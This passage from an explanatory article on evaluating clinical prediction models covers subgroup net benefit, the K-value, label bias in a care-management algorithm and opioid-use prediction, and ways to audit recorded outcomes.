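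The reversal amounts to only 0.01 points per person on a 100-point scale, so the example shows that the two measures can disagree, but not that it matters much. Treating everyone in group 1 and using the model in group 2 would raise the average by about half a point over either of the other policies. This third policy also has the highest net benefit in each group, because net benefit and utility always rank policies the same way within a group. The conflict arises only when a clinic has to choose the same policy for both groups.

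### Three steps and the K-value

Wang and colleagues propose a check for analysts who have a pooled result and want to know whether to trust it:

1. Calculate net benefit within each relevant group. Groups that are large enough to sway the pooled figure come first, along with those in which earlier trials suggest that treatment works differently.
2. Compare the signs. If the model beats the alternative in every group, or loses in every group, pooled net benefit and pooled utility agree whatever the values of a − c, provided that treatment helps true cases in each.
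3. If the signs differ, work out how unequal a − c would have to be to reverse the verdict.

The tipping point for the third step comes from setting pooled ΔU to zero:

K = k₁/k₂ = −(n₂ × ΔNB₂)/(n₁ × ΔNB₁).

The team call this the K-value, by analogy with the E-value in epidemiology, which measures how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away a finding. For SCORE2, with men as group 1, K is 0.00345/0.00160, or 2.156. Treating everyone would be the better single policy only if a statin were worth more than 2.156 times as much to a man who would otherwise have an event as to a woman who would. In the quality-of-life example, K is about 1.31, and the actual ratio is just above it at 60/45, or about 1.33.

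With three or more groups, the sign of the weighted sum depends on more than one ratio, so the analyst has to try plausible values of a − c for each group and see whether the sign changes.

Those values can come from clinical trials. If a model detects a disease that patients already have, a − c is the average effect of treatment in a trial of people with that disease. If it predicts a future event, a − c can be taken as the relative risk reduction, as λ was in the diabetes and lung studies, provided treatment helps only people who would otherwise have had an event.

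Among people without known vascular disease, a meta-analysis of 27 trials found relative risk reductions of 28% in men and 15% in women for each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cholesterol. The ratio of the men's reduction to the women's is 1.867, which is below the K-value, so the pooled conclusion about SCORE2 holds. Wang and colleagues also tried a hypothetical 12% for women, which raises the ratio to 2.333 and reverses the conclusion. Multiplying each sex's difference in net benefit by that sex's relative risk reduction gives the size of the effect.

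| Risk reduction in men and women | Ratio | Advantage of SCORE2 over treating all, in events prevented per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 28% and 28% | 1 | 26 |
| 28% and 15% | 1.867 | 3.5 |
| 28% and 12% | 2.333 | −1.7 |

The pooled verdict would change if the true figure for women were below 13% instead of the estimated 15%, a difference that would be hard to detect even in large trials. This matters little, because the pooled advantage is close to zero either way. The differences within each sex are much larger. On the trial figures, choosing SCORE2 over treating everyone is equivalent to 45 more events per 100,000 in men and 52 fewer in women.

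### Do statins work less well in women?

The gap between 28% and 15% may be too wide. *Lipoprotein Metabolism, Dyslipidemia, and Lipid-Lowering Therapy in Women* reports that statins prevent major cardiovascular events about equally well in both sexes, citing a meta-analysis of 174,000 patients, the same number as in the one Wang and colleagues used. *Sex and hypertensive organ damage* reports that statins prevented stroke comparably in men and women in that research, but describes the wider question as debated. Early reviews found weaker effects in women without previous heart disease. *Review of Lipid-Lowering Therapy in Women from Reproductive to Postmenopausal Years* attributes this largely to the limitations of early studies, and notes that a later trial, in which 38% of participants were women, found a similar reduction in risk for both sexes. If the true ratio is nearer to 1, SCORE2's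 pooled lead is more secure than the trial figures for each sex suggest.

If statins cut risk by 28% in men and 15% in women, the calculation's 3% threshold for both sexes implies that a needless prescription harms a man almost twice as much as a woman. It is hard to see why muscle pain would differ that much. In its own statin example, *The continuous net benefit* assumes that the harm is constant and the threshold varies with how well the drug works, which seems more natural.

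On that assumption, if 3% is the right threshold for men, the threshold for women should be about 5.5%. Sparing a woman an unnecessary statin would then count for more relative to missing an event, so SCORE2's advantage among women would grow. The pooled result would favour SCORE2 no matter how weakly statins worked in women. If 3% is instead right for women, the threshold for men should be about 1.6%, and treating every man would look even better. Anyone who uses the K-value should therefore first ask whether the groups should share a threshold.

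Where the harm of a needless intervention is the same in every group, a different unit avoids the problem. Net benefit can also count true negatives:

Net benefit for the untreated = TN/N − (FN/N) × (1 − t)/t.

This version of net benefit is measured in units of d − b, the harm that a healthy patient avoids. Wang and colleagues mention it only to point out that it is misleading when d − b varies between groups. But if d − b is the same in every group and a − c is not, analysts can calculate this net benefit at each group's own threshold and add the results, weighted by group size.

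### What recalibration would change

The conflict over SCORE2 may come from inaccurate predictions in men. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues found that SCORE2 somewhat underestimated risk in England. Men whose real risk was 4% could therefore score 2.5% and get no statin. Part of the error came from the definition of cardiovascular disease, because the predictions fitted better when the researchers counted fewer types of event. Another possible cause is that SCORE2's developers didn't account for people who began preventive treatment during the studies. Its predictions would then mix treated and untreated risk, but a doctor deciding whether to start treatment needs the untreated risk.

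Apart from chance variation in the data, a well-calibrated model never does worse than treating everyone or treating no one. If SCORE2 were recalibrated separately for men and women, neither sex should lose by using it, and pooled net benefit and utility would agree. Recalibrating it on both sexes combined might not be enough, as Hoessly's example showed.

Wang and colleagues left recalibration out of their three steps because people who appraise a published model often lack the data to correct it. Even with those data, recalibration guarantees that a model is at least as good as the default policies, but not that it is better than another model in every group. When two calibrated models each do better in a different group, choosing between them by pooled net benefit can still lead to the wrong choice.

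### The argument over subgroup curves

Statisticians had disagreed about subgroups for a decade before Wang and colleagues wrote. Some had suggested that one pooled decision curve could serve patients with different thresholds. An older patient, for whom surgery is riskier, would read the curve at a higher threshold. Kerr and colleagues objected in 2016 that this works only if the disease is equally common in each group and the model's predictions have the same distribution in each. They constructed two groups with thresholds of 40% and 60%, and two models with almost identical pooled curves.

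| Net benefit | First group, at 40% | Second group, at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Model I | 0.202 | 0.140 |
| Model II, read from the pooled curve | 0.196 | 0.134 |
| Model II, calculated within the group | 0.143 | 0.191 |

Model II is much better than model I for the second group and much worse for the first. The pooled curves put model I slightly ahead, so someone reading only those would pick it for everybody. Kerr and colleagues concluded that analysts should draw a separate curve for each group whose benefits or costs differ.

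Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg replied in a 2017 letter, demanding compelling evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, the three recommended starting with the whole population because subgroup data are often limited.

The worry about thin data is justified. If a model were no better or worse than treating everyone, the difference in net benefit would have opposite signs in two groups half of the time by chance. With four groups, the signs would be mixed seven times out of eight. In the colorectal cancer study, adding race raised net benefit in two groups and lowered it in two, so the results would go directly to the third step of the check, even though every difference was small enough to be due to chance. A K-value calculated from such figures would be a ratio of two mostly random numbers.

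The demand in the letter seems to conflict with the same three researchers' bus-route argument in the 2019 guide, that a policy's advantage need not be statistically significant. The two positions are compatible if the best estimate for a small group also draws on the results for everyone else. Suppose a model gains 2 cases per 1,000 patients overall but appears to lose 10 per 1,000 in one small group, with a standard error of 15. If groups typically differ from the overall figure by about 5, the group's own result should get a weight of 5²/(5² + 15²), or 10%. The best estimate for the group is then a gain of 0.8 per 1,000, so the overall conclusion still holds for that group. With a standard error of 2, the weight would be 86% and the estimate would be a loss of more than 8 per 1,000.

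Van Calster and Steyerberg also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Wang, so it partly revises their own earlier position. The paper still accepts pooled analysis as a reasonable starting point when subgroup estimates are imprecise, but it rejects an analogy with clinical trials that makes pooling look safe. A trial's average effect is still a correct average when a drug works better in some patients than in others, whereas pooled net benefit may not even identify the policy with the higher average utility when a − c varies. Checking the groups is therefore necessary to interpret the pooled figure, even for someone with no interest in fairness.

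Wang and colleagues' paper also goes further than Kerr and colleagues' warning about thresholds and prevalence, because the measures in its quality-of-life example disagree even though thresholds and prevalence are identical. Kerr and colleagues had already stated that net benefit assumes an equal benefit for every true case. Wang and colleagues add a way to tell how unequal the benefits must be before the pooled verdict is wrong.

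The objection about thin data is weak for SCORE2, because the English cohort contained 3.2 million adults of all ages, and even the part aged 40 and over gives precise results for each sex. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for researchers, recommends reporting every subgroup analysis whatever its result, and notes that important differences may mean a model needs adjusting for particular groups.

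Wang and colleagues varied group sizes, thresholds and error rates, and found that pooled net benefit and utility conflicted less often when one group was ten times the size of the other. This is because the smaller group has little influence on either measure. Suppose a model adds 0.005 to net benefit in a large group and takes 0.020 from a group a tenth of its size. Pooled net benefit rises by 0.0027, and pooled utility would fall only if treatment were worth more than 2.5 times as much to a true case in the smaller group as to one in the larger group. The model would comfortably pass the check, but if a − c were equal in both groups, the harm per person in the smaller group would be four times the benefit per person in the larger group. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest evaluating minority groups for fairness even when they can't change the pooled result.

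## Care management and opioid use: when the recorded outcome is wrong

Sensitivity, accuracy and net benefit all compare a rule's recommendations with recorded outcomes. If doctors overlook an illness more often in one group, more of that group's sick patients are recorded as healthy. When the rule also misses these patients, they are counted as true negatives, and none of the three measures reflects the harm.

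The best-known example is an American care programme that ranked patients by predicted cost as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that the scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

### Thirty patients without a diagnosis

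Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are ill, and doctors never diagnose 30 of them. A rule with t = 10% flags 200 people, including 56 of the 70 with a diagnosis. The records can't show how many of the 30 undiagnosed people the rule flags, so the table gives three possibilities.

| | In the records | True, if it flags none of the 30 | True, if it flags 6 | True, if it flags 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
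| True positives | 56 | 56 | 62 | 80 |
| False negatives | 14 | 44 | 38 | 20 |
| False positives | 144 | 144 | 138 | 120 |
| True negatives | 786 | 756 | 762 | 780 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 56% | 62% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 81.2% | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Net benefit | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Net benefit of treating all | −0.033 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recorded sensitivity matches true sensitivity only if the rule flags diagnosed and undiagnosed patients at the same rate, as in the last column. A model that relies on past visits and test results will probably flag a smaller share of undiagnosed patients, because they tend to have had fewer of both. If it flags six undiagnosed patients, it misses 38 ill people in total, 24 of whom are recorded as true negatives. If the comparison group has complete records and a sensitivity of 80%, the recorded equal opportunity difference is zero, but the true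 difference is −18 percentage points.

Net benefit behaves differently, because the records make it too low. If the rule flags h undiagnosed patients, each counts as a false positive when it should be a true positive, so

True net benefit = recorded net benefit + h / (N × (1 − t)).

Undiagnosed patients whom the rule misses don't affect its true or recorded net benefit, but the records make the rule look closer to perfect than it is. When it flags six undiagnosed patients, it achieves 47% of the possible benefit, compared with 57% according to the records. The records overstate its advantage over treating everyone, which is 0.047 rather than the recorded 0.073. A better model can also score lower on the records. Flagging ten more undiagnosed patients would raise true net benefit by 0.010 but lower recorded net benefit by 0.001.

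Training a model on the same records also shifts the threshold. If the records miss 30% of cases at every level of risk, a model calibrated to them gives a 10% risk to people whose true risk is 14.3%. A clinic with a 10% threshold then leaves out everyone whose true risk is between 10% and 14.3%, and a calibration plot drawn from those records still looks perfect.

### Predicted cost as a stand-in for need

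Care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Choosing who gets a place is a polar decision, because places are scarce and most candidates would benefit. Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

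At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes than White patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so a score that accurately predicted cost underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' behaviour all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

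To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict. The simulation also never gave a place to a sicker White patient. Three new models, which the team trained in the same way to predict different outcomes, are a more realistic guide.

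| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the predicted outcome from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

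The count of chronic conditions may itself be biased, because it depends on diagnoses and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9). The true difference in illness could therefore be larger than the measured one. The blood pressure and laboratory results are a useful check because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although someone still has to take the measurement.

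### What happened after 2019

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the company worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This result describes the scores, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients got a place in the care management program.

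Government Technology identified the product as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. It reported that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company in October 2019, telling it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm was not discriminatory. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms based on race and ethnicity. A search for algorithms that use race as an input would have missed Impact Pro, which did not use it.

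A federal rule from 2024 prohibits health care providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", as McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the federal health department announced in June that the rule's core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026).

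### When untested patients count as healthy

Cost was an obvious substitute for need, but an ordinary diagnosis can also be a poor record of illness. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe a problem they call disparate censorship. Researchers often treat patients without a test result as healthy, so that

recorded outcome = true outcome × tested,

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If doctors test one group less often, its recorded disease rate falls even when its true rate is the same.

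In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared testing of Black and White patients in the emergency departments of two American teaching hospitals, matching them on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, 9.5% of Black patients and 10.3% of White patients had a blood culture, which detects serious infections. If the relative gap was the same among patients who had infections, the records would show about 8% fewer infections among Black patients than among equally ill White patients. However, most of the missing tests might have been negative, and then few infections would have gone unrecorded.

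Black patients were more likely (19.3% vs. 17.2%) to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage. The direction of the error can therefore differ between diseases, even in the same hospital.

Such errors matter more in training when group membership is easy to detect from the data. In an experiment on medical images, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. The models mostly learned the right pattern from the other group when the images revealed little about group membership, but accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group when membership was easy to detect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that mislabelling a disadvantaged group's positive cases affected equal opportunity much more than leaving the group out of the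 training data.

These results complicate the case for using race as a predictor. Adding race to the colorectal cancer model improved calibration, but if doctors had under-recorded recurrences in one group, the model would have underestimated that group's risk. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that dropping a predictor generally improves predictions of the true outcome when, with the other predictors held fixed, that predictor is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

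Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care management data. One model predicted cost from current health, past costs and demographic details, including race. A simpler model used current health alone. At every programme size, the simpler model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Because the simpler model left out both past costs and demographic details, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race.

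### Prolonged opioid use in three stages

Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, studied a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be using opioids months later. They counted a patient as a prolonged user if the records showed a new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery. They evaluated the model in three stages:

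1. On 8,301 patients held back from the Stanford data used to build it.
2. On 397,150 patients of the veterans' health service, without changing the model.
3. On a fifth of the veterans, after retraining it on the rest.

At each stage, the team compared groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, diabetes, depression, obesity, the severity of other illnesses, and earlier opioid use. Patients counted as "opioid-exposed" if they had at least one opioid prescription between a year and 30 days before surgery. The team measured standardised net benefit (net benefit divided by the outcome rate) at thresholds from 0 to 80%.

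| | Stanford | Veterans, original model | Veterans, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Thresholds at which the model was useful, all patients | 10% to 50% | 20% to 60% | 10% to 80% |
| Threshold at which treating all has zero net benefit, opioid-exposed patients | About 20% | About 50% | About 50% |

Prolonged use was more common among the veterans (34.3%) than at Stanford (14.7%). For opioid-exposed patients, the model was useful over a narrower and higher range of thresholds. Naderalvojoud and colleagues interpret this as a loss of clinical utility and suggest that such groups may need their own thresholds.

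The difference in outcome rates explains most of the shift more simply. Treating everyone has zero net benefit when the threshold equals the outcome rate, so the last row shows that about 20% of opioid-exposed patients at Stanford and 50% of those in the veterans' service had the outcome. If a 20% threshold is right for some preventive measure, such as a follow-up call about pain, offering it to every opioid-exposed veteran is a good policy that a model will struggle to improve on. The threshold depends on the harms and benefits of acting, so a higher outcome rate is no reason to raise it.

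The team also propose parity in standardised net benefit as a test of fairness. As in the colorectal cancer study, however, treating everyone already scores higher in groups where the outcome is more common. At a 20% threshold, treating everyone scores 75% in a group with an outcome rate of 50%, and 52% among the veterans as a whole. The upper thresholds are also hard to justify. At 80%, a needless intervention counts as much as four missed cases. That would suit only a very harmful intervention, and the team do not specify one.

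Before retraining, the model underestimated risk for opioid-exposed veterans with predictions below 60%, so a clinic using a 20% risk threshold would have left out some veterans whose true risk was above it. Retraining nearly doubled the net benefit in this group.

None of the three stages tested whether a new prescription was the right outcome to predict. A new prescription could indicate addiction or appropriate treatment for lasting pain. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients' pain tolerance differently. If that makes doctors less willing to prescribe opioids to Black patients, a low recorded rate of prolonged use among them may partly reflect untreated pain. The retrained model is better at predicting prescriptions in the veterans' service, but not necessarily harm.

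The study also excluded everyone who died within a year of surgery. Every measure therefore leaves out patients who died of an overdose in that year, even though overdose is among the worst outcomes such a rule could help prevent.

### Treatment during follow-up

A correct diagnosis can also mislead if treatment has changed who falls ill. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists the effects of interventions among the known problems with models that support decisions.

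Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 people would fall ill without treatment, and a rule flags 80 of them. In the first group, everyone flagged gets a treatment that prevents half of the cases. Only 40 of the 80 then fall ill, along with the 20 whom the rule missed, so recorded sensitivity is 40/60, or 67%. In the second group, nobody gets the treatment, and recorded sensitivity is 80%. The untreated group appears better served because its recorded sensitivity is 13 points higher, even though 40 more of its members fall ill.

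Obermeyer and colleagues recognised that the programme could have improved the health of the patients it enrolled, and they ran several checks that ruled out a large effect. In the opioid study, surgeons who were already worried about a patient may have prescribed less, which would make a high-risk patient look like a false alarm. An auditor can reduce the problem by using outcomes from before the rule was introduced, or by recording who received treatment and estimating what would have happened without it.

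### Checking the records against a test

The most direct remedy is to test some patients regardless of what their doctors decided. Suppose that, in the opening example, the rule flags six of the patients whose condition was never diagnosed. An auditor could run 444 tests, covering all 144 flagged people without a diagnosis and a random 300 of the 786 unflagged people without one. The auditor would find the six, and about nine more in the random sample. Scaling the sample result up to all 786 gives an estimated sensitivity of 62%, with a 95% interval from roughly 52% to 70%, which is enough to reject the recorded figure of 80%.

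An audit must include patients who were not flagged, because most of the missing cases are among them. It also needs a separate sample from each group to determine whether under-recording differs between groups.

A small sample can also help choose a better outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients from the care management data, half Black and half White, and found that this sample was large enough to identify which of the three outcomes in Obermeyer and colleagues' table produced the least bias. This method can only choose among outcomes already recorded.

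Statistical correction may help when further testing is impossible. Chang and Wiens first train a model on tested patients only. They then give each untested patient an estimated probability of disease, instead of assuming the patient is healthy. They retrain the model until these estimates settle, taking into account how likely each patient was to be tested. In simulations and on partly simulated sepsis data, this narrowed the gap between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients. But the method provides no information about kinds of patients whom doctors never test. It also assumes that group membership has no effect on disease once the other predictors are known, which was not true of the predictors in the diabetes screening model.

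An auditor can work out how wrong the records would have to be to change the conclusion. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops this kind of analysis for several fairness measures. In the opening example, the rule's true sensitivity is between 56%, if it flags none of the 30 undiagnosed patients, and 86%, if it flags them all. The rule would have to flag 24 of them to match a group with a sensitivity of 80%.

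### Comparing how often groups are flagged

Some measures do not use recorded outcomes. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires a rule to flag the same share of each group. Matos and colleagues advise considering such measures when recorded outcomes may reflect inequities that a model should not reinforce, such as unequal access to care. Of the 63 metrics in their review, 15 need no outcomes.

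The care management algorithm would have passed a check for under-selection of Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. An auditor who looked only at these rates might have concluded that it favoured Black patients. Enforcing equal selection rates would have reduced Black patients' share of places to 11.9%, although they were sicker.

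Flagging rates can also hide a large gap in sensitivity when a disease is rare. The share of a group that a rule flags is

π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate,

so a gap in sensitivity is multiplied by the prevalence. In the opening example, the rule flags 20% of the group with incomplete records. A group with the same true prevalence and false positive rate, but a sensitivity of 80%, would have 21.8% flagged. The 18-point gap in sensitivity appears as a difference of 1.8 points, which chance could easily produce in groups of 1,000.

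A more informative version, conditional statistical parity, compares flagging rates among patients who are similar in relevant ways, such as the number of chronic conditions they have. In the care management data, this comparison should have shown that Black patients were less likely to be selected than equally ill White patients. It still depends on accurate records of those conditions, so matching patients on blood pressure or laboratory results from random testing would be better than matching them on diagnoses.
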